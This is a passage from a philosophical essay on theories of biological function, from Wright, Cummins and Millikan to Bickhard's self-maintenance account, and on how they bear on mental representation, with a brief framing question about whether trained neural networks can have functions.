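# Self-Maintenance Theories of Function and Representation, and Their Verdict on Trained Networks

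## What a theory of function had to explain: the debate before 1990

A thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything else it happens to do. Biologists often attribute functions to hearts and courtship dances, and since nobody designed a heart, philosophers have long tried to explain what makes such claims true. Two answers have dominated since the 1970s. According to selected-effects theories, a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favored earlier parts of its kind. According to causal-role theories, a part's function is its contribution to whichever capacity of a larger system an investigator wants to explain. According to the more recent self-maintenance theories, a part has a function because it helps maintain a system that in turn maintains the part.

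The choice matters beyond biology, because many philosophers explain representation through function. A belief or brain state represents something when it is about that thing and can be right or wrong about it, and being wrong is much like a heart's failure to do its job. So a theory of which things have functions may also determine which things can represent. Trained networks, meaning artificial neural networks whose numerical weights come from a learning procedure, are the obvious hard case today. They don't feed or repair themselves, so if functions belong only to the parts of self-maintaining systems, they might have no functions of their own, and nothing they compute would be about anything.

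### The heart and its noise

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, name two things that a theory of function has to explain. The first is why the part is there. Saying that the heart is for pumping also says something about why animals have hearts. This is strange because a heart has to exist before it can pump, and causes ordinarily come before their effects. Philosophers call this explanatory side of function teleological, after the Greek word for an end or goal. The second is how a part can fail. A heart that can't pump is a bad heart, but one that pumped silently would only be unusual. Functions set a standard by which a part performs well or badly. This feature is usually called normativity, though the word doesn't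 imply that the part has a duty.

We can explain why a part of a tool is there by what its maker believed it would do. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, gives the example of the upright piece of a sundial, which is there because someone believed it would cast a useful shadow. Suppose instead that a chunk of a ruined building fell into a mosaic, and the locals have told the time by its shadow ever since. The chunk serves as a sundial, but its shadow doesn't explain how it got there. Hearts have no maker either, but they are everywhere, and their usefulness surely has something to do with that.

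In 1959 Carl Hempel set the terms of the discussion by treating an explanation as a deduction, in which the thing to be explained must follow from stated laws and facts. Cummins retraces what happens when you apply this to the heart. If an animal is healthy, and could not be healthy without circulation, then its blood circulates. It doesn't follow that the animal has a heart, since an artificial pump could circulate the blood instead. Adding the premise that only a heart can circulate blood makes the deduction valid, but that premise is false. Ernest Nagel defended this kind of premise with the example of chlorophyll, which green plants do seem to need for photosynthesis. Cummins replies that the left kidney has the function of clearing waste from the blood, though a person with a good right kidney can do without it.

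### Wright's formula and Boorse's hose

Larry Wright avoided this problem in his 1973 article *Functions*. He proposed that Z is the function of X when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they make noise, so pumping is their function and the noise is not. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), Wright's definition could be this short partly because he no longer required explanations to be deductive. On this looser view, we explain something by identifying factors that made the alternatives less likely, and those factors can include a part's effects.

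Wright also distinguished functions from lucky benefits. The philosopher Peter Schwartz cites an example from the biologist George Williams. A flying fish would die if its weight didn't bring it back down to the water, but bringing it down isn't the weight's function, because the fish would have weight anyway.

In *Wright on Functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse described several things that satisfy Wright's formula but have no function. In one example, a laboratory hose springs a leak and releases gas. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a result of the leak, so by the formula, releasing gas is the leak's function. In another, an obese man doesn't exercise because of his weight, and he stays obese because he doesn't exercise. The formula implies that the function of his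 obesity is to prevent exercise. Godfrey-Smith gives a simpler example, in which a small rock in a fast stream stays in place only because it holds up a bigger one; otherwise the current would carry it away.

Even someone who accepts these results faces a further problem, because a function sets a standard that its bearer can fail to meet. On Wright's account, if the man took up running despite his weight, his obesity would be malfunctioning. Effects that keep their own causes in place are common, and the word "because" in Wright's formula covers all of them.

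### Giving up on why the part is there

A year before Boorse's article, Cummins had proposed dropping the demand that caused the trouble, namely that the function of a natural part explain why the part is there. In his view, we cite the function to explain how the whole manages to do something.

On his definition, a part of a system has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity of that system. The part has the function of doing F when it can do F in the system and the analysis adequately accounts for the capacity partly by appeal to that ability. For example, an assembly line can turn out cars, and we explain this by breaking the job into tasks. Each worker's function on the line is the task we cite in the explanation, whatever else the worker can do.

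Cummins argues against explaining a trait's presence by its function, using the example of the contractile vacuole, a small sac that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel the water that seeps in. Their marine relatives also have the sac, although water tends to seep out of them. The sac is presumably there for the same reason in both, so the reason can't be that it expels excess water. On Cummins's account, an organism has the sac because its genes specify it, and the mutations that alter genes happen regardless of what the sac does. Selection can remove a bad set of genes from the population but cannot change what the genes specify.

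Godfrey-Smith points out that researchers in whole fields, including biochemistry and much of neuroscience, make claims about function with no apparent thought of evolution. One strength of Cummins's account is that it fits those claims as they stand. Another is that it allows a trait to keep its function when circumstances change. If flying stopped helping pigeons to survive, their wings would still have a function in flight, and an anatomist would still want to know how they performed it.

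Cummins's account seems to give the heart the function of throbbing, relative to an analysis of the circulatory system's capacity to make a throbbing sound at various speeds, because the heart's beating explains that capacity. Cummins anticipates this objection. He argues that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, with a complicated organization accounting for the difference. Explaining a noise by the noises that make it up does poorly by this standard. But he concedes that this is a matter of degree, so the heart still has a throbbing function, even if there is no point in mentioning it. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) adds the example of clouds. In an analysis of the water cycle, clouds have the function of making rain, which fills the streams and keeps the soil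 moist. Millikan grants that clouds function as rainmakers but denies that they have a purpose.

Failure is a bigger problem for Cummins's definition than clouds are. On that definition, a part must be able to do F in order to have F as its function, so a heart too diseased to pump has apparently lost the function of pumping and can't be failing at it. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a causal-role theorist can reply that a part malfunctions when it can't do what other parts of its type do in the analysis. That works well enough for hearts, most of which pump. But Millikan had already raised two difficulties for answers of this sort. First, if types are defined by what things can do, it is unclear what puts the broken item in the same type as the working ones. Second, failure may be the usual outcome for some types. For example, a typical mating display may well attract no mate.

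### Selected effects

Millikan's own theory keeps the link between what a part does and why it exists, and explains that link historically. Roughly, an item has F as its function (her term is "proper function") if it is a copy of earlier items that did F and it exists partly because they did F. Karen Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends a closely related view, on which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favored it. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, finds the idea already in three papers that Goblot, a French philosopher of science, wrote at the beginning of the twentieth century.

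Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants than animals whose hearts pumped badly, and the descendants inherited the genes for those hearts. Your heart therefore exists partly because your ancestors' hearts pumped. Earlier hearts did the pumping that explains yours, so no effect precedes its cause. Those hearts also thumped, but the thumping did nothing to spread the genes. Boorse's hose is no longer a counterexample either, because the leak is not a copy of earlier leaks that lasted by releasing gas.

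Millikan stresses the problem of failure most. A diseased heart is still a heart, and its function is still to pump, because of where it came from, whatever it can do now. The same is true of a can opener that can't open a can. Resemblance doesn't matter, as she shows with a piece of driftwood that looks just like an oar but isn't one.

Cummins argues that selection can't change what the genes specify, and he is right about individuals. A protozoan has a vacuole because it inherited the genes for one. But Millikan's claim is about why those genes are around to inherit, and that depends heavily on what earlier vacuoles did. A selected-effects theorist can also allow that an inherited part has lost its old function, as the penguin's flipper has lost the function of flight. Godfrey-Smith accounts for this by counting only the effects that kept a trait in place during recent selection.

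Another objection was that William Harvey worked out the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection, so selection couldn't have been part of what he meant by "function". Millikan replies that she isn't describing what people have in mind when they use the word. She compares her definition to the identification of water as H2O, which chemists made long after people could recognize water. Neander thinks this concedes too much. She defends the selected-effects theory as an analysis of a concept, and argues that biology needs a normative notion of proper function.

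The theory's drawback is that nothing about the present determines what a part is for. If a mutation gives an animal a new and useful organ, the organ has no function until selection has had time to act. Millikan even accepts that if an exact double of a person formed by chance, its heart would have no function.

Godfrey-Smith borrows a less exotic case from the biologist Richard Levins. In many invertebrates, heat speeds up development and produces a smaller adult. Fruit flies need to be large in dry air, because small flies dry out. For one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the flies grow large in the cooler, dry places, where they need to. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, and the same chemistry works against the flies. Godfrey-Smith denies that the Middle Eastern flies' chemistry has the function of adjusting their size, since they would have it whether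 it helped them or not. That verdict is reasonable if a trait's function has to explain why the trait is there, but it may seem less obvious to someone who wants to know what keeps these flies alive today.

Millikan and Godfrey-Smith both accept Cummins's notion of function as well as the historical one, and Godfrey-Smith warns against trying to merge the two. Mossio and colleagues later tried to merge them by looking for effects that both explain why a part exists and contribute to the system as it is now.

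### From failing to being wrong

Teleosemantics is the attempt to derive representation from function. A representation has content, meaning a way the world would have to be for the representation to be true, and most philosophers think that anything with content must be capable of being false. It is hard to explain how a representation could be false using causes alone. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If a mental state is about whatever causes it, Joan's state is about cats or small foxes, since a small fox caused it, and she has made no mistake. In the same way, anything else she might seem to mistake for a cat would become part of the content.

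Fred Dretske's proposed solution, in 1986, began with what he called indication. One state indicates a condition only if, given that state and normal channels of information, the condition is certain to hold, so a state cannot indicate something that isn't so. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it, just as a heart can have the function of pumping and fail. Dretske proposed that to represent something is to have the function of indicating it.

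In the standard example, certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog's tongue shoots out. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet thrown by an experimenter, and the frog snaps at that too. If causes determined content, the firing would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog would be right both times. On a selected-effects theory, the content depends on why selection preserved the mechanism, which is that it fed ancestral frogs when the moving speck was a fly. The firing therefore represents a fly, and it misrepresents when the speck is a pellet.

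The frog's visual state could also represent frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. These mostly went together where the frog's ancestors lived, so the history of selection doesn't obviously favor one description over the other. Millikan chooses food, because only food benefited the ancestors. Neander, in later work, chooses the small, dark, moving thing, because the visual system's own function is to respond to such things. On her reading, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though it isn't food. This disagreement is awkward for teleosemantics, because its main attraction was its account of error, and its defenders can't agree on whether the textbook example of an error is one.

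Frogs inherit their fly-catching, but people don't inherit concepts like that of a carburetor. If only natural selection over many generations could confer functions, much of human thought would have no content. Teleosemanticists therefore widened the notion of selection, with David Papineau adding learning in 1984 and Dretske adding conditioning. On Dretske's mature version, as Godfrey-Smith reports it, an inner state C acquires the function of indicating a condition F when learning recruits C as a cause of some movement because C indicates F. For example, a rat might get food only if it presses a lever while a tone sounds. If some state of its brain occurs with the tone, the reward strengthens the link from that state to the pressing. The state then has the function of indicating the tone, and it misrepresents if it occurs in silence.

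Godfrey-Smith noticed that the rat's brain state fits Wright's formula, since it controls the pressing because of what it indicates. But it doesn't fit the main clause of Millikan's definition, because it isn't a copy of earlier states in a lineage. Dropping the copying requirement would admit learned states, but also Boorse's counterexamples. Millikan has a separate clause for learned states, which lets a new item derive its function from that of the older mechanism that produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson has since proposed a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some items last while others disappear, without copying. Connections between neurons meet this condition as a brain develops and learns. Training an artificial network also strengthens some connections and weakens others because of their effects, so whether those connections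 have functions may depend on whether the looser notion is good enough.

### Organisms and flames

Other thinkers had set ancestry aside and asked how the parts of an organism depend on one another. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1790 that these parts are causes and effects of one another. Leaves feed the tree that grows them, whereas no gear in a watch makes another gear. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology*, place this idea near the start of the tradition that led to present-day accounts of organisms as purposive. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed a modern version, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. In their account, a cell's reactions make the molecules, including those of its membrane, that keep the same reactions going in one place. Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist,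 tried to describe this circular dependence mathematically. He held that whatever makes an organism's parts is itself made by the organism. Later theorists call mutual dependence of roughly this sort closure. None of these thinkers was competing with Wright or Cummins. Although later theories of function descend from their work, Maturana and Varela even held that purpose and function belong to an observer's description and not to the cell.

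The other idea came from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. A far-from-equilibrium system, unlike a stone, ceases to exist when the flow of energy and matter through it stops. The standard example is a candle flame. Its heat melts wax and vaporizes the liquid that the wick draws up, and the vapor burns and gives off more heat. The hot gas rises, and fresh air flows in from below, bringing oxygen. If a jar is placed over the candle, the oxygen runs low and the flame soon goes out.

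Convection cells are another case. If you heat a thin layer of oil from below, the heat first passes through without moving the oil. Once the bottom is sufficiently hotter than the top, the oil turns over in a regular pattern of cells, with warm oil rising in one part of each cell and cooler oil sinking in another. If you turn off the heat, the pattern vanishes. The cells contribute less to their own persistence than the flame does, since the burner underneath does nearly all the work of sustaining them. Nahas and Sachs report that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks even flames and whirlpools lack real purpose, because they persist through their surroundings and not through work of their own.

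The flame's heat fits Wright's formula. The heat is there because it vaporizes wax, and the vaporizing is a result of the heat. This explanation doesn't depend on ancestors or on an investigator's interests. But the same is true of Boorse's cases, so a theorist who wants to base function on loops like the flame's has to say how the two differ. The leak differs because a hole in a hose needs no upkeep and lasts until it is repaired, while a flame must keep burning to exist. Obesity is harder to distinguish, because fat tissue does need a steady supply of energy and belongs to a living body, which, like a flame, is far from equilibrium.

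## Functions as contributions to self-maintenance, 1993 to 2002

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, based a theory of function on the difference between things like the hole and things like the flame. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), he wanted to explain representation through function, so he couldn't use a notion of function that depends on what an observer wants to explain. An observer already represents things, which would make the explanation circular. He also didn't want to rely on evolutionary history, because he argued that the first system with functions can't have got them from earlier systems that had them.

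### Two ways to last

Some things, such as atoms, last because it takes energy to break them up. Physicists say that an atom sits in an energy well, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. An atom sealed off from everything else would still be there billions of years later. As Bickhard explains in *The Interactivist Model* (2009), a far-from-equilibrium process lasts only if something keeps it going.

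Some far-from-equilibrium processes depend entirely on something outside them to keep going. A chemist can hold a vat of reacting chemicals far from equilibrium by pumping in fresh ones, and patterns may form in the vat, but only the pumps maintain them. A candle flame helps keep itself going, and Bickhard calls such a process self-maintaining.

A flame, however, has no other activity to switch to when the wax runs low. Bickhard contrasts it with a bacterium described by the psychologist Donald Campbell. The bacterium keeps swimming as long as it is heading toward more sugar. If it is heading toward less, it tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive only when it is heading toward more sugar, and the bacterium changes what it does accordingly. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its condition of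 being self-maintaining.

To do this, a system needs at least two ways of keeping itself going, some means of telling situations apart, and a switch that selects among those ways according to the situation. It also needs machinery that changes slowly enough to stay fixed while the bacterium swims and tumbles. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard identifies metabolism with the upkeep of this machinery. He also imagines a cell that has a complex metabolism but only "burns" sulfur. Such a cell would fall somewhere between the flame and the bacterium.

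In Bickhard's basic notion of function, anything that helps keep a far-from-equilibrium process going serves a function for that process. This covers both the flame's heat and the bacterium's swimming. (In his theory, the bacterium's switching also contains the beginnings of representation, because it involves an anticipation of how swimming will go.) Function is always relative to a system. Bickhard notes that a heart might serve a function for a parasite while being dysfunctional for the parasite's host.

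This relativity helps with Boorse's obese man, whose weight stops him from exercising and so perpetuates itself. Bickhard's 1993 definition seems to count his inactivity as functional, because it treats any consequence of a pattern as functional if it makes the pattern more likely to persist or recur. In later papers, Bickhard asks what something contributes to the stability of a far-from-equilibrium system. If that system is the man, his inactivity has no function, because it does nothing to keep him alive. But the theory needs a principle for choosing the system.

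In *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, Christensen and Bickhard (2002) focus on systems they call autonomous, which interact with their surroundings as an integrated whole and do at least some of the work that holds them together. A rock isn't autonomous. Its bonds outlast the cooling of the magma that formed them, and splitting it produces two smaller rocks. A cell split at an arbitrary point usually falls apart into its chemicals, because the processes that held it together were going on inside it. The howl of a loudspeaker that picks up its own sound sustains itself in a way, but the amplifier supplies nearly all the power. Christensen and Bickhard apply the term broadly, counting species and cities as autonomous systems too. They say reproduction holds a species together.

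### From serving a function to having one

Bickhard starts from what it is for a part to serve a function, and from that he has to explain what it is to have one. If function were only a matter of serving, a stopped heart would be no more of a failure than a stone, since it serves no function, and Bickhard would have the same trouble with malfunction as Cummins. Selected-effects theorists avoid this problem by starting from the function a part has, which the part serves when it succeeds in doing what it is for. The 2002 paper doesn't derive having a function from serving one, and Christensen and Bickhard even allow that a part's history may help to settle which functions it has. Bickhard gives the derivation in papers he wrote alone.

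Bickhard's account relies on what he calls functional presupposition. A process can usually serve its function only if certain other conditions hold, and Bickhard says that the process presupposes these conditions, meaning only that it needs them. Some of them lie outside the organism, such as oxygen in the air. When another part of the organism produces one of these conditions, that part has the function of producing it.

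In his example, an animal stays alive only if food and oxygen reach its tissues, so distributing them serves a function. Distribution requires a suitable carrier, such as blood, that circulates through a system of vessels, so the circulatory system has the function of supporting that circulation. Blood won't circulate unless something in the heart's position pumps it, so the heart has the function of keeping the blood moving. A heart that stops is failing to do something the rest of the body still needs, regardless of what ancestral hearts did. The heart also thumps, but nothing else in the body needs the thumping, so making a noise isn't one of its functions.

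A part can also serve a function that it doesn't have. Suppose a doctor hears a patient's odd heart murmur and operates in time. The noise helped keep the patient alive, so on Bickhard's definition it seems to have served a function. The heart still doesn't have the function of making noises, because the patient's other organs work just as well without them. It may seem wrong to say the noise served a function at all, and Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions are a challenge for his account.

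Calf muscles are a less contrived case. When people sit still on a long flight, blood moves poorly through their legs and can clot, because circulation there depends partly on leg movement. Christensen and Bickhard ask whether calf muscles have the function of pumping blood. They think the question is baffling for a selected-effects theorist, who would have to find out whether selection ever favored the muscles for pumping blood. On their own approach, the muscles serve that function whenever they help, even if selection shaped them only for walking.

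Substitutes are more of a problem for the derivation. When a patient is on a heart-lung machine, the machine moves the blood, and the tissues no longer need the heart to do it. On a strict reading, the diseased heart has then lost its function and so isn't malfunctioning, though a surgeon wouldn't describe it that way. Bickhard could appeal to the body's general organization. He writes that a kidney has the proper function of filtering blood because the other organ systems, as organized, presuppose that something in that place will filter it. But this organization would have to be more lasting than the body's current needs, and he would have to say what determines it.

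### Two lions

Bickhard's main objection to selected-effects theory is that it makes functions epiphenomenal, meaning that having a function makes no causal difference. He borrows an example from Millikan in which a lion pops into existence by chance, molecule for molecule identical to a lion in the zoo. On the selected-effects theory, only the zoo lion's organs have functions, because the new lion has no ancestors. Yet both hearts pump, and the two animals would do the same things in the same circumstances. Bickhard reasons that only a thing's present state can cause anything, and that its history isn't part of that state. So if having a function consists in having a certain history, having a function can't cause anything.

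Christensen and Bickhard make the same argument in 2002 and consider the reply that selection is a causal process and that scientists routinely appeal to remote causes. They answer that a remote cause can explain why a heart exists, but a function that *consisted* in that history would have no effects. They admit that this will bother only people who think functions ought to be causal properties.

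I think many perfectly good properties aren't causal in this sense.

A perfect forgery buys the same groceries as a genuine banknote, which differs only in where it came from. Bickhard's own functions don't clearly have more causal effect than functions that depend on history. The heart's pumping keeps the lion alive on any theory, and the further fact that the pumping serves a function doesn't seem to cause anything more. Bickhard can fairly make the weaker claim that, on his theory, two lions in the same state and surroundings can't differ in their functions.

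The best-known double is a human one, which the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into his exact replica. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it couldn't recognize his friends or mean anything by its words, because it had never encountered anything before. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan is more concerned with its lack of an evolutionary past. She accepts that its organs work neither properly nor improperly "except relative to an observer's interests". She writes that if its brain would make good soup, that is as much the brain's function as thinking.

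Millikan's argument is based on how sciences group things. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog because frogs' genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes and selection removes most harmful changes. Humans resemble one another for similar reasons. Swampman belongs to no species and resembles Davidson only because the two have the same inner structure. Millikan concludes that no standard for human organs applies to Swampman, and that he is neither tall nor short, since those words compare an individual with its biological group.

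She may be right about standards that come from a species, but the remark about soup seems to go too far. If Swampman's heart stops, he will soon die, whatever observers are interested in. A selected-effects theorist can reply that keeping him alive is only a causal role, but no observer picked out that role.

Papineau (2001) gives a different defense in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. It concerns the content of beliefs and desires but could also apply to functions. Papineau used to say that a good enough theory could overrule our intuitions about Swampman. Then a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat, since his theory implied that they had no beliefs or plans. Papineau agreed that it would clearly be wrong.

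Papineau now argues that imaginary cases are irrelevant to teleosemantics, which he takes to be a theory of which states actually play the roles of belief and desire. In an imaginary world, other states might play those roles, and we would care about the creatures that had them. Similarly, a thirsty traveler in an alien desert would be just as glad to find a drinkable liquid that isn't H2O, but the chemists' theory of water is about the liquid that people actually drink.

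Papineau concedes to Bickhard that classifying states by their selection history clearly doesn't pick out causally efficacious properties, but he thinks it can still be informative. If someone is spinning cotton on a machine that started out as a bicycle, knowing the machine's origin helps explain why it spins badly.

This is a good answer to the lions, but Papineau says that actual counterexamples would be a real threat, and Bickhard has a candidate, a useful new trait that selection hasn't yet had time to favor. Selected-effects theorists generally accept that such a trait has no function, but they can't dismiss the case as imaginary. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, likewise argues that the core of the Swampman objection still holds when real organisms replace the fictional one. A related complaint is that teleosemanticists commit what philosophers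 have called the phylogeny fallacy, which is to explain how something works now by its evolutionary history. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, examines whether they do.

Lalor (1998) takes a middle position in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, keeping the requirement that content depend on a causal reason for a structure's continued presence but arguing that Swampman's states can come to meet it. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts might mean nothing at first, but that his brain would start correcting them as soon as he looked around. If such a short history within one individual is enough, the two camps are much closer than they seem in the lion example.

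### Usefulness before selection

Christensen and Bickhard also argue in the 2002 paper that a theorist who traces all biological norms back to selection has assumed a norm at the start. They point out that selection favors a mutation only if it does something useful for the organism, and usefulness is already normative, because whatever is useful is good in some way.

A selected-effects theorist can answer that selection requires only that some variants leave more descendants than others because of what they do. "Useful" is then shorthand for whatever has that effect, and implies no norm. Bickhard can't easily object, since he too explains usefulness by its effects, as whatever helps a system to last. If a causal contribution of this kind can be normative, he is right that functions can exist without prior selection. If it can't, the selected-effects theorist has assumed no norm, but Bickhard's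 own theory has none either. So the circularity argument works only if contributions to persistence are already normative, which is what he needs to show.

Christensen and Bickhard also consider why other philosophers have avoided appealing to usefulness. One reason is that almost anything could be useful in some circumstances, and Millikan has argued that functions based on what a system needs aren't well defined. Christensen and Bickhard reply that selection couldn't work either if usefulness had no regular pattern. That is a reasonable point against anyone who relies on selection, although a pattern across many generations may not determine what is useful to one animal now.

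### Schlosser and McLaughlin

Two other writers of the same period also defined function by what a part does for its system. In *Self-re-production and functionality*, the biologist Gerhard Schlosser (1998) argued that people generally ascribe functions to traits for what they do now, regardless of their origin. On his definition, a component of a complex system is functional if, under certain circumstances, it is necessary for its own "re-production". This includes both renewal within one lifetime, as when a body keeps renewing its heart, and the reappearance of a trait in the next generation. The system must also be able to achieve re-production in different ways as circumstances vary.

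A flame has only one route, so its heat has no function on this definition. The requirement is close to Bickhard's recursive self-maintenance, but Bickhard thinks simpler systems have functions too. Schlosser's phrase "under certain circumstances" also helps with spare parts such as Cummins's left kidney, which becomes necessary if the right one fails. Likewise, the diseased heart keeps its function while the machine runs, because the patient would need it without the machine. But the phrase is too loose on its own. In some circumstances, a patient survives only because a doctor hears a murmur, and Schlosser needs a reason to exclude those.

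Peter McLaughlin's *What Functions Explain* (2001) defines function partly in terms of benefit. It starts from an old distinction between two kinds of purpose. In external teleology, the end has value for an outside agent who wants it. A sundial's upright, for example, benefits whoever wants to know the time. In internal teleology, the good belongs to the thing itself. Roughly, McLaughlin holds that a part has the function of doing something when doing it is good for the system and that benefit in turn helps to reproduce the part. Reproduction here includes an organism's constant rebuilding of its own body. Obesity that only prevents exercise fails this test because it does the person no good.

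But McLaughlin then has to say what is good for a system. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, argues that his account rests on the value judgment that persistence is the only good and the only goal of biological systems. She questions whether such an account can explain function in purely natural terms.

### A norm or a condition of survival

Bickhard faces a similar question. It would be odd to say that a candle flame did something badly when it went out under a jar. An animal dies if its heart stops pumping, but perhaps pumping too is only a condition of survival, and saying that the heart "is supposed to" pump adds nothing.

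The traditional reason for thinking so is an argument associated with David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is". On the usual reading, if the premises of an argument contain only factual terms, any new term in the conclusion has to come from a definition, and replacing each new term with its definition leaves a purely factual conclusion. Bickhard objects that some definitions don't allow this replacement. David Hilbert's axioms of geometry define "point" and "line" by how points and lines are related, and they supply no phrase that could replace either word. The objection is fair, but it doesn't produce a norm, and Bickhard himself says that it only removes a supposed impossibility.

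His positive case rests on the two ways of lasting. An atom persists without upkeep, whereas a cell ceases to exist without it, so whether the upkeep succeeds makes a real difference to the world. In a note, he explains that contributions count as functional in relation to stability, which isn't itself normative. The resulting norm is conditional. An animal's heart has to pump if the animal is to survive, but the theory gives no reason why the animal should survive.

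Christensen and Bickhard consider the charge that their account is circular because it explains norms by autonomy, which may itself seem to be a normative idea. They reply that autonomy combines two physical conditions, holding together and doing work. Rocks meet only the first, and many processes meet only the second. This answers the charge against the definition, but it doesn't explain why holding together should be a standard for anything.

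A conditional norm may be enough for hearts, though, since nobody thinks that a heart has a duty to pump. It separates success from failure without an observer and allows for degrees of failure. Christensen and Bickhard describe a simple system of three processes, each of which works only while the other two stay within a certain range. If one process leaves its range, the damage depends on how much the rest of the system relies on it. Heart failure is lethal because it stops the delivery of nutrients to cells, and every process in the body depends on what cells do with them. Mild shortsightedness in a monkey directly affects only how it guides its movements by sight. The monkey may find less fruit or misread its companions, but it may also compensate by listening more carefully. On the selected-effects theory, both parts fail to do what selection favored them for, and nothing in the definition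 makes one failure worse than the other.

Selected-effects theorists have no better answer to why their standard should count. It is also just a fact that earlier hearts pumped and that this helped spread the genes for them. Papineau, who defends the selectional approach to content, says he has always found it mystifying that anyone thinks biology helps with normativity. If he is right, a condition of survival is no worse a basis for function than a record of past selection, and the choice between them has to rest on other grounds, such as which cases each gets right.

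But the conditional norm applies to more than organisms. A flame also has conditions of survival, and its heat helps to meet them. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that theories of this family ascribe functions too liberally. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, describe a more recent alternative, in which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, reproduction, development and helping. Limiting functions to organisms excludes flames, and requiring regularity excludes the lucky murmur. On this account, Holt's question about persistence arises for each goal.

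## Representation as anticipation: Bickhard's interactivism, 1980 to 2009

Bickhard developed his theory of function to support a theory of representation that he already held. In his 1973 doctoral dissertation, he modeled an organism and its environment as two simple machines, each receiving the other's outputs as its inputs. In *Inter- and En- activism*, Bickhard (2016) dates the next step to 1980, when he argued that a system's indications of what it could do next might be true or false, and so could be representations. He added the account of far-from-equilibrium systems in 1993. On the whole view, which he calls interactivism, a self-maintaining system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its interactions with them will go.

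Bickhard disagrees with most theories of representation, which start with a link between a state inside an animal and something outside it. He thinks representation can't begin there.

### Codes and their readers

In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S. This is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the code works only for people who already know the dots, the letters and how they correspond. Bickhard concludes that a code changes the form of a representation and borrows its content from another representation. If every representation were a code, there would be no original content to borrow. He calls the view that all representation is encoding *encodingism*.

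Morse code is a human convention, but natural connections have the same problem. For example, the number of neutrinos that physicists count in a detector down a mine depends on nuclear fusion in the sun. People can learn about the sun from this count only if they already know about neutrinos, fusion and the link between them. Bickhard thinks activity in the optic nerve has the same limitation. It depends on what is in front of the eyes, but nothing in the activity itself indicates what it depends on.

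There are also too many natural connections. When someone looks at a wooden table, the causes of their brain activity include the table, the light in front of their eyes, the table as it was a moment ago, the trees that supplied the wood, the sunlight that fed the trees, and so on back to the Big Bang. A theorist can pick out the table as the cause that counts, but the brain has to do so without a theorist's help.

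A defender of encoding can answer that nobody has to read the optic nerve. Other parts of the brain use its activity, say to guide a hand to the table, and this use singles out the table from the other causes. Millikan and Dretske both rely on use in roughly this way. The answer is good, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that the connection is enough by itself. Bickhard also thinks that use matters most, so he disagrees with Millikan and Dretske about which facts about use determine content.

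His more general argument concerns how a representation is related to its content. Philosophers call a relation internal when a thing couldn't be what it is without it, as an arc of a circle couldn't be that arc without its relation to the circle's center. A mark on paper is related to its meaning externally, because it would be the same mark whatever it meant. If all mental states had their contents externally, an interpreter would have to supply those contents, and it would need representations of its own to do so. Psychologists call this imagined interpreter a homunculus, a little man in the head who reads the brain's signals. His representations would need an interpreter too, and so on without end. Bickhard thinks this regress can stop only at a representation that has its content internally.

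Bickhard also argues that representation must have arisen from things that weren't representations, since nothing represented anything thirteen billion years ago. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that learning can only test combinations of concepts the learner already has, so the basic ones must be innate. Bickhard replies that this only moves the problem back in time. Representations exist, so something must have been able to produce them, and if evolution could, Fodor has given no reason why learning couldn't.

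### Five requirements and four rivals

An experimenter can see that a frog has made a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Bickhard wants a theory to explain how the animal itself could detect a mistake, at least sometimes. He calls a mistake that the animal can detect "system-detectable error." If animals couldn't detect their errors, they couldn't correct their behavior or learn from them, and they plainly do both.

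An old skeptical argument seems to show that you can't find out whether you represent the world correctly. You would have to compare your representation with the world, but you have access to the world only through your representations. Philosophers often set this problem aside as unsolvable. Bickhard reasons that the argument's conclusion must be false, because learning happens, and he blames the assumption that representations are encodings.

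He ends up with five requirements for a theory of representation:

1. **System-detectable error.** The system can sometimes register that it is wrong, without an outside observer.
2. **Accessible content.** The content can make a difference to what the system does.
3. **Comparability.** The system can compare the content with what it represents.
4. **Internally related content.** The representation couldn't be what it is without having that content.
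5. **Emergence.** Representation can arise from things that don't represent.

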